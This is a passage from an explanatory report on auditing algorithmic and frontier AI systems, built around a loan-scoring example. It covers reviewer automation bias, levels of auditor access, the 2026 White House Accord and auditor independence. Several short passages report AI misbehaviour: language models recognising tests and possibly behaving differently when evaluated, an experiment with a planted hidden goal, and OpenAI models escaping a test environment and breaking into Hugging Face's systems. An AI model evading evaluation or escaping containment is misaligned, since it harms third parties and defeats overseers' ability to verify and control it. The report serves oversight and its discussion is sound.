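One of the best studies, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure in case descriptions based on real hospital patients. The clinicians saw some cases without help, some with predictions from an ordinary model, and some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also received heat maps explaining the predictions by showing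 which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. These maps could have revealed that a biased model was using the wrong part of the image.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

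The harm from the biased model was far larger than the benefit from the ordinary one. Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, and that recovery could easily be due to chance.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Online participants judged product reviews and answered law-school entrance questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were.

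Readable models don't solve the problem either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Only some could see how the model calculated its prediction. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting what it would do. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. A points table is still worth considering because auditors can check it more easily, but the bank shouldn't expect its clerks to catch more errors just because they can read the table.

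Explanations can help if they make checking easier than redoing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this with 731 people who looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong route easy to spot, people followed wrong advice less often. A clerk can compare €41,000 with €0 in two seconds, but she has no way to verify thirty attribution values.

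*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. In this study of 199 participants, the think-first designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but participants liked the most effective designs least. A bank that chooses its review screen based on clerks' preferences may therefore choose one that is less effective at preventing reliance on wrong suggestions.

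*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments on *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to machines as such. The last experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. This is only mildly reassuring, because a reviewer who gives too much weight to any confident recommendation will still miss the bank's errors.

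### Telling a real review from a rubber stamp

Reversal rates and time per case are easy to collect from the logs, but neither is conclusive evidence of whether reviewers examine cases properly. If reviewers overturn 0.5% of refusals, the model may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading the files. A median of eight seconds per case is strong evidence of inadequate review, but longer times don't prove that reviewers are careful, since someone can leave a file open for fifteen minutes while answering email.

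Planted errors can help tell these explanations apart. Suppose reviewers overturn 10 of 2,000 refusals in a year. The bank takes 60 old cases, puts one serious mistake into each, such as a missing zero in the income, and mixes them into the queue. If the reviewers catch 54, a low reversal rate probably means there was little to correct. If they catch only 6, they find about one error in ten, so the 10 reversals suggest roughly 100 real errors, of which 90 got through. This estimate assumes that the reversals were correct and that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Real errors are often harder to spot, so the true number could be higher.

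A supervisor should also have a second officer reconsider a random sample of confirmed refusals without seeing the score or the first result. The supervisor shouldn't set a target for reversals, because reviewers could meet it by overturning easy cases. It should also separate routine confirmations from appeals. People who appeal often have a reason to think the bank is wrong, so an appeals desk that almost never reverses a decision deserves more suspicion than a clerk who rarely reverses one during routine confirmation.

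### One applicant at a time

All these rights depend on the person harmed to notice the problem, ask for the explanation, understand it and pursue the complaint, usually while she still needs the loan. CK had to go to court over a €10 phone contract. Edwards and Veale (2017) argue in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use a right to an explanation well.

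A single explanation also can't reveal a pattern across decisions. If the bank counts the income of 3,000 freelancers a year as zero and 2% of them ask for a review, it reviews 60 decisions. Its senior officer could decide all 60 in the applicants' favor and leave the rule in place for the other 2,940. Each letter would be accurate, but no recipient could tell from hers alone that freelancers fare worse than employees with the same earnings.

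The usual reply is to let organisations act for many people. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue for her, and member states may allow such bodies to act without anyone's authorisation. In 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU accepted a German law that let a consumer federation sue Meta without a mandate or identifying a particular victim. The EU's 2020 directive on representative actions lets approved organisations seek both an order to stop a practice and compensation for consumers. Article 110 of the AI Act, which according to ai-act-law.eu has applied since 27 July 2026, adds the Act to the laws this directive covers.

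US borrowers can join a class action under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the law caps punitive damages for the whole class at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. For a large bank, paying that could cost less than rewriting its letters. Coloradans have no right to sue under SB 26-189.

The reply is convincing about the burden, provided somebody funds the organisations. Whether it is convincing about patterns depends on what the letters contain. A consumer group that collected 200 copies of the bank's first letter would have 200 people with "low recorded income" and no evidence of a common rule. With 200 copies of the second, it would see the same sentence about two years of tax returns and could challenge that rule. But to prove that the rule turns away freelancers who would have repaid, it would need the bank's records on everyone else.

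## Giving auditors enough access

A consumer group with 200 refusal letters can't see the bank's records on everyone else, but an auditor might be able to. In an *audit*, the auditor examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A conclusion such as "no unfair treatment found" could be based on three weeks of test questions or two years of work inside the company, so readers need to know what the company let the auditor see.

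### What each kind of access reveals

With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Suppose she sends the loan model 1,000 pairs of made-up applications that are identical except that one applicant earns a salary and the other earns the same amount from freelance work. In this invented example, the freelancer scores lower in 870 pairs, by nine points on average. This is solid evidence of a disparity, but it doesn't explain the cause. Freelancers might default more often, or the vendor might have trained the model badly.

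*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least query access. Queries give concrete evidence about the particular system, work on any type of model, and let auditors test situations that haven't come up yet. The paper also claims that query results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This claim is too strong for large language models, because some of them recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, warns that this awareness could make safety evaluations unreliable.

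*Grey-box access* adds some internal information. For example, the vendor might share its test logs, and the auditor would learn that the vendor measured an 11-point gap in March. *White-box access* adds the model's weights and code. These add little for the loan model, because the auditor can query it again. They matter more for a language model, because they let the auditor retrain it or attack it in ways that queries don't permit.

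The answer in this case is in the training data, which white-box access typically leaves out. Refused applicants have no repayment record, so the vendor had counted them all as defaulters. Of the 2,400 freelancers it marked this way, 1,900 came from banks with a two-year income rule. The model had learned those banks' policy instead of how freelancers repay. The auditor can now recommend removing the 1,900 records and retraining the model.

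*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to data, documentation and internal test results. A contract that grants only "white-box access" may omit all of these, so contracts should list them separately.

Internal records can show who knew about a problem. The minutes of the vendor's release meeting show that the head of testing reported the gap and the sales director asked to release the model anyway. At the bank, an email shows that the head of lending received the vendor's warning a month before the designer applied, but told nobody about it. A supervisor needs this evidence, which testing the model cannot provide, to decide whether to order a correction or impose a fine.

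*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining access to systems, staff and documents, because an auditor can check each against the others. Staff know things nobody wrote down, such as what a clerk enters when a freelancer has only one tax return. But they may withhold information from an auditor or move awkward discussions to a channel she can't read.

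An experiment described by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, suggests how much access can matter. Researchers planted a hidden goal in a language model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. The evidence is thin because it comes from one planted goal, and it doesn't show whether the weights, the training data or both helped.

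### Right about the model, wrong about the company

Suppose the vendor retrains its model, and the auditor correctly finds that version 3.3 treats employees and freelancers alike when their inputs are the same. The bank will still refuse the designer, because its own rule sets her income to zero before the model receives it. Reading the report as clearing the bank would be what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls an *abstraction error*, which means treating a finding about one part as enough to judge the whole.

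They describe four ways this happens in companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, and each has a counterpart in lending. Sound components can add up to a harmful system, as in the designer's case. An auditor can examine the best-known product and miss a riskier one, such as a cheaper variant that the vendor sells to phone shops. Settings can change after the audit, as when the bank moved its pass mark from 55 to 60. A company can also protect its public interface well but its internal systems badly. The vendor might have excellent login controls for banks but keep thousands of borrowers' records on an open server.

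Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the company as a whole, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They also want a certificate to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those change, as the approval in the bank's own pre-launch review does.

Auditing a whole company costs more, and the audit criteria are harder to write than a limit on an error rate. For a small vendor, it would be sensible to audit the path of one decision from application to appeal. This would catch the income rule without an inspection of every product.

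### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell a brief check from a deep one. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it. The costs are their rough estimates, and the last row gives their view as of January 2026.

| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
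| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; key staff | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff across the company | White-box access to all models; all training data; accounts of computing use; authority to examine any decision | Tamper-evident logs throughout; several independent teams; inspections at short notice |
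| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major training runs that the company didn't disclose | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or hardware, or collusion between several parties | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |
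| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness | Achievable now | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all developers near the frontier and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At level 1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value, which some other professions wouldn't consider an audit.

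These prices are for companies with billions in revenue. Two people could probably rerun the loan model on sampled cases, read the training file and interview some clerks in a month or two. Every regulator could copy one part of the scheme, the rule that a report must state its level and what the auditor took on trust. A statement such as "We queried version 3.3 for three weeks and saw neither the training data nor the bank's rules" would stop most readers from drawing the wrong conclusion.

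A single level can still mislead, because it combines length, breadth and depth. An auditor may see one monitoring system in great detail and nothing else, which fits no column of the table. A report should therefore list the access the company gave and any requests it refused. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors already do when a client withholds evidence.

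### What changed during 2026

In December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access, and many had no more access than an ordinary customer. Evaluators typically tested a model once, and companies often updated it without inviting them back. Public reports frequently omitted the methods, and some didn't name the evaluator. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that is.

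Access then deepened quickly, at least at a few companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information on how they used and monitored AI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the companies rather than a particular release. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of its system for monitoring AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about.

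The next visit followed an accident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days investigating at OpenAI instead of the planned two. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

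Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators employee-like access too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a six-person METR team had started, with company equipment, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic doesn't pay METR and cannot veto its reports, and that OpenAI had not yet published its plans.

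Embedding evaluators is a large improvement on giving them a few weeks of queries. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason, which is that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

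However, the companies still set the terms. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight, and other critics want stronger government supervision. Access like a risk team's also falls short of level 3, where the auditor may examine any decision, including those the risk team never sees. Illinois has gone beyond promises and requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that six companies have also told the White House they will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. But unless someone specifies how much access auditors get, a company could still meet a duty to hire one by allowing only three weeks of queries.

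### Public disclosure or confidential audit

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication can't replace this kind of audit, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Anthropic makes a similar case for its own safety information, citing misuse and commercial secrets. Critics of confidential audits worry that the public has to trust an auditor who was given access by the company. An auditor who wants to be invited back may soften its criticism.

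Companies that object to giving outsiders access usually cite trade secrets. A loan vendor may fear that an auditor who has seen its training methods will take them to a rival. Other fields have dealt with this problem for decades. In US patent cases, experts may read the other side's source code on a secured computer at the offices of that side's lawyers, where they can't take copies and someone logs each visit. Companies planning a merger put sensitive figures in a "clean room" that only a separate team may enter. AI companies can also use confidentiality agreements and bar auditors from joining a competitor for a year.

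The security objection is that a thief could use an auditor's account to steal the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues answer that an auditor using a company laptop in the company's office is a smaller risk than one who logs in over the internet. On this view, deeper access can be safer than shallow access if the auditor works on site. But these controls can go too far. If the company screens every page of the auditor's notes, it can learn what she is about to criticise and prepare for it.

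How much the public learns depends on the final report. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four options: no announcement, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report with evidence. They warn that a bare statement may create a false sense of security, since readers could take the review itself as a good sign. They recommend detailed reports at least quarterly. Under their proposal, the company could remove sensitive details but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluator would say whether the removals affect the conclusions.

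Practice in 2026 fell short of this. OpenAI's terms let it redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. METR's report on the four companies left out some supporting context without marking each omission. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) is a better model. For that review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark wherever its conclusions depend on evidence readers can't see.

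The loan vendor has good reasons to keep its weights and borrowers' files confidential, but not to hide the 11-point gap in its own test logs, the disparity the auditor found with her paired applications, or which of her requests it refused. If the contract lets the vendor stop the auditor from reporting these facts, the audit is nearly useless to applicants.

### Protecting people who look for faults

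Companies also worry that an audit will produce evidence for a lawsuit. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that a security consultant had written about a data breach. Some of this risk is unavoidable because audits are meant to find faults. Contracts can at least require an auditor who receives such an order to tell the company and ask the court to keep the material confidential.

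Auditors also face legal risk. A researcher who sends a bank 1,000 made-up loan applications may break its terms of use, and the bank could close her account or accuse her of fraud. A *safe harbour* is a promise or a law that protects people who test in good faith and within agreed limits. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to adopt safe harbours that apply only to those who follow established good practice. Without this condition, the protection would also cover someone who found borrowers' records and posted them online. A contract protects only invited auditors, so an uninvited researcher like the one above would need a law or a public promise from the bank.

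### Tools for auditors outside the company

Many auditors work without an invitation from the company and depend on whatever tools they can find. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations and catalogues 390 tools for AI audits. At least 184 help auditors choose or manage standards, and at least 116 measure how a system performs. Only about a dozen give outsiders controlled access to a company's models or data, a similar number support campaigns for change, and two help auditors communicate their results.

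An auditor of the loan model could therefore choose among dozens of free programs to calculate the gap between employees and freelancers. She would find far less help with learning which banks use the model or working with the freelancers it affects. Those steps come first because she has to think of a group before she can calculate a gap for it.

Difficulty getting data was one of auditors' most frequent complaints. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," one civil-society auditor said, adding that companies usually give access to people who will say nice things. Some platforms had raised the price of access or ended it. Others made auditors declare their purpose in advance, which gives a company time to prepare. Auditors who collected data themselves had to keep repairing programs that broke whenever a website changed.

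One journalist preferred to analyse outputs, calling inside access a potential trap because it gives such a limited view. Analysing outputs works for a public website, where anyone can collect them, but it is much harder for loan decisions, which each applicant receives privately.

The study is limited because Ojewale and colleagues recruited largely through their own contacts, held 22 of the 27 interviews with people in North America, and stopped collecting tools in September 2023. The shortage of access tools probably reflects a lack of legal power more than a lack of programmers, since most such tools work only if the company cooperates.

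### A legal right to data

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives some outsiders that power. Article 40 covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers can ask them for data that is already publicly accessible, such as posts and view counts. *Vetted researchers* can also obtain internal data to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content.

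For internal data, a researcher applies to a national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, guidance from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, explains that applicants must disclose who funds the project and commit to publishing the results, and that they get only necessary and proportionate data. If the coordinator approves, it sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and it must then suggest an alternative. The coordinator decides whether to accept the changes. This deals with the auditors' complaint because the company no longer chooses who gets access.

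Results have come slowly. The detailed rules date from July 2025, and the application portal opened that October. The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had yet obtained any data.

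Researchers using the older route to public data, which has run since 2023, describe unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) also reports that the data platforms supply differs from what ordinary users see, so researchers may be studying something no user experiences. Enforcement is possible but takes years. The Commission has fined X in its first decision against a platform for breaking the Act, and it has accepted commitments from AliExpress.

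Even if platforms cooperated fully, researchers would still face two problems. The first is that they have to specify the data they need before they know what the company holds, as *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out, and the rules don't settle which categories of data a platform must provide. The second is funding, because researchers need data to win a grant and need a grant to get through the application for data, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025).

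Article 40 doesn't apply to banks, but a similar law for lending could avoid much of this by specifying in advance the minimum data banks must share. For every application, that might include the declared income, the income the bank used, the score, the decision and any later repayment, with names removed. A university working with the consumer group could then compare freelancers and employees who earn the same. A bank that wanted to withhold the data would have a fixed number of days to persuade the supervisor.

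## Choosing, paying and supervising auditors

Unlike a university studying the bank's data, a commercial auditor usually has a reason to please the company it examines, because that company chose it, pays it and may hire it again next year. Suppose the loan vendor offers a small firm €60,000 to audit its model. The vendor could limit the audit to salaried applicants, for whom version 3.2 works well. It could instead hire the consultants who designed its fairness tests last year, who would then be judging their own work. Or it could receive an honest forty-page report on the 11-point gap for freelancers and send its client banks a one-page summary headed "independently audited". In each case, it could truthfully say that it had hired an outside auditor.

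### The White House Accord

Six large AI companies have made a promise with the same weakness. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the companies' leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and xAI, now part of SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed on some deadlines with the administration's AI task force, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

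| Commitment | Deadline | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from breaking into other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum has to be |
| An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
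| An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what "independent" means, and when the audit must end |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems | The companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee ignores a report |

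Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive its first report in 2029 without breaking its pledge. Even if it broke the pledge, it would face no penalty under the accord, which creates no new regulatory requirements.

The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. The White House statement of 3 December describes companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean helping to run those controls. An auditor who monitors a model every day and then reports on the quality of the company's monitoring is in the same position as the loan vendor's consultants.

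Executives at auditing firms have criticised these gaps. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, because the accord has no rules on assessors' qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would also stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers' firms sell such audits, and strict entry rules would keep out some of their cheaper competitors, but readers can check the criticism against the accord itself, which is about a page long.

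The administration argues for voluntary commitments. According to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the accord sets expectations and that the companies' leaders will provide the oversight and transparency people need. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and argued that the companies will police each other because a serious failure could destroy them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Trump also fears that restrictions would make the United States lose its lead over China. The accord leaves room for later legislation.

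Speed is probably the best argument for this approach. The companies went from signatures to deadlines in about nine weeks, while the EU has waited years for its technical standards. A statute passed in September would also have had to define an auditing profession that barely exists. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor quoted in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), sees the accord as a way to balance regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including on safety.

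The argument that companies will police each other is weaker. OpenAI has a strong incentive to expose a fault at Google but can't see Google's internal tests, and a company's reputation suffers only from faults that become known. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also quoted by NPR, doubts that self-policing deserves so much trust after this year's hacking incidents. NPR also reports that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before. Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His description seems about right, provided someone now writes the missing rules.

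### Who should qualify

An audit needs more than one kind of expertise. As Desai explains, technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. The loan audit needs someone to rerun the model and someone to interview the clerks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms combine their skills under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole report.

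They also propose independence rules, most of them borrowed from finance. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they examine, and should wait for a period before moving from an auditor to a client or the other way. Audit firms should keep auditing strictly separate from consulting and avoid depending on one client. Other fields often define dependence as earning more than 10% or 15% of fees from a single client.

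The rule on dependence is hard to apply to frontier AI. A firm that worked only for the accord's six signatories, and earned the same from each, would get almost 17% of its revenue from each one. There are also few people to do the work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised organisations had a few hundred full-time staff in total, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Many other experts hold shares in the companies. The proposed compromise would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions if they disclose their interests. A lead auditor could then contribute little more than its name while a subcontractor does the substantive work, so the lead should at least have to sign the findings.

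Developers of the riskiest models who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise to use independent external evaluators, unless they cannot find qualified ones. A shortage of evaluators can therefore release developers from the promise, so a regulator should ask whom a developer approached and what access and fee it offered. Signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed by January 2026. But unlike the accord, the code has a public authority behind it, because the AI Office can use it in judging whether a signatory has met its duties under the Act.

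The EU controls who can become a notified body, an outside assessor of some high-risk products. Each member state names an authority that designates and monitors these bodies. A country may leave the assessment of notified bodies to its national *accreditation* body, which checks whether assessors are competent and impartial. Under Article 31 of the AI Act, a notified body may not help to design the systems it assesses or sell advice that would compromise its independence. If the loan vendor had to use a notified body, it couldn't choose the consultants it used last year.

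Accreditation shows that an assessor can do the work properly, but not that it did so in a particular case. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling its breast implants with industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the EU held that, under the rules of the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, though they had to act on signs of trouble. An audit rule for the loan vendor should therefore require unannounced checks that the model in use is the one that was audited.

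### What to check against

In a financial audit, the company prepares accounts and the auditor collects evidence on whether they follow published accounting rules. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to AI. In what it calls a *criterion audit*, the auditor checks a company's documented claims against criteria fixed in advance and gives a conclusion on each one. The paper includes a worked example for New York City's law on hiring tools.

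A criterion for the loan model could be: "Among borrowers who repaid in full last year, the share of freelancers scored below 60 exceeds the share of employees scored below 60 by no more than five percentage points." Two competent firms given the same loans should reach the same answer, so the vendor gains little by shopping for a lenient auditor. The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether five points is fair, because that is up to the legislator or supervisor.

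However, an auditor may overlook anything that isn't on the list, such as the bank's two-year income rule. The contract should therefore let auditors report serious problems outside the criteria and include some paid time to look for them.

Certificates use fixed criteria too, but often about something other than what a buyer imagines.

| Standard | What it is evidence of | What it doesn't certify |
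|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The vendor has a system for managing AI within a stated scope, with policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and reviews | That any particular model is accurate, fair or lawful |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The firm that issues 42001 certificates meets requirements for competence and procedure, if an accreditation body has checked it against the standard | Anything about the vendor, or that each certificate is right |
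| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it met this standard's requirements, including technical tests | Compliance with the law, or good behaviour in situations outside the tests |

The vendor could obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its model rejects 19% of good freelance borrowers, as long as it had a proper process for finding and discussing the problem. It could also limit the certificate's scope to "development of our customer-support chatbot" and still display the logo beside the loan model, so a bank should ask for the scope statement first.

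AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, and includes more testing of the product. Desai describes a new package that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 and repeats the technical tests every quarter. SOC 2 is an accountant's examination of a company's controls over areas such as data security. Schellman provides accredited services of the kind Desai discusses. Quarterly tests suit the vendor's language model that reads bank statements, because the underlying model may change several times a year. They wouldn't establish anything about the scoring network, which isn't an agent.

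### Who selects and pays

The US energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in late 2001 after hiding large debts. Andersen would have risked losing both fees by challenging the accounts, so a rule that payment can't depend on the audit's result would have helped little. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about AI auditors and list several alternatives to payment by the audited company.

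| Who pays | How it would work for the loan vendor | In its favour | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The vendor picks a firm and pays it €60,000 | Quick, and the vendor bears the cost of its own risks | A firm that reports the gap loses next year's contract |
| An industry levy | Lenders pay into a fund, which assigns an auditor | The auditor owes the vendor nothing | Lenders may gain control of the fund's board |
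| An insurer | The vendor's liability insurer pays and sets the premium by the result | The insurer loses money if the auditor misses a costly fault | Refused freelancers seldom sue, so the insurer has little reason to care about them |
| The state | The supervisor sends its own examiners | Examiners can have legal powers and need no repeat business | Low pay, budget cuts, or a government that wants the industry to grow |

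Brundage and colleagues consider payment by insurers or regulators especially promising, but recommend no single model because evidence is scarce. Two of the co-authors work for the company behind AIUC-1. Insurers have a strong interest in estimating risk accurately, but mainly for losses that lead to claims, such as those from a data breach.

A levy needn't be large. In a country where lenders score two million applications a year by machine, 50 cents per application would raise €1 million, enough for 20 audits at €50,000 each.

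The best evidence on payment comes from a field experiment on pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did.

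For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, and smoke is easier to measure than an AI system's fairness. Still, many of the same audit firms worked under both systems, so the dishonesty evidently came more from the arrangement than from the people.

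For credit scoring, the supervisor should probably choose the auditor at random from an approved list and pay it from a levy. If the vendor has to pay the auditor directly, the supervisor should still choose the auditor, set the scope of the audit and approve any dismissal.

### What to report, and to whom

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the twelve months before or after the audit, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. The auditor must give an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.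 The platform must send the report to the European Commission and the national regulator, and publish a version of it within three months of receiving it.

This fills several gaps in the accord, but the first reports, from late 2024, were uneven in quality. Auditors still gave negative conclusions on individual duties at several large platforms, even though the platforms were paying them. But the Act leaves many terms undefined, and auditors often measured a platform against benchmarks the platform had set. Some declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones readers most wanted to know about. Nobody seems to have remeasured a sample of the results, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so it is hard to judge how many of the positive conclusions are correct.

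If the lending vendor set its own benchmarks, as the platforms do, it could define unfair treatment as a gap of more than 15 points. Even an honest auditor would then give a positive opinion despite the vendor's 11-point gap.

Brundage and colleagues want company boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, to receive the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Companies should be able to correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. For the loan vendor, a useful rule would require the auditor to write the public summary and send it directly to every client bank. The summary should open with the criteria the model failed, then name the versions and groups the audit left out. The vendor could publish a reply but couldn't issue a shorter summary of its own.

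### Who inspects the auditors

Before 2002, accounting firms in the United States mostly supervised each other. In one routine review, Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report, which Andersen published about a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy. Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

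| Question | Before 2002 | Under the 2002 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor? | Often the managers whose accounts it checks | A committee of independent directors |
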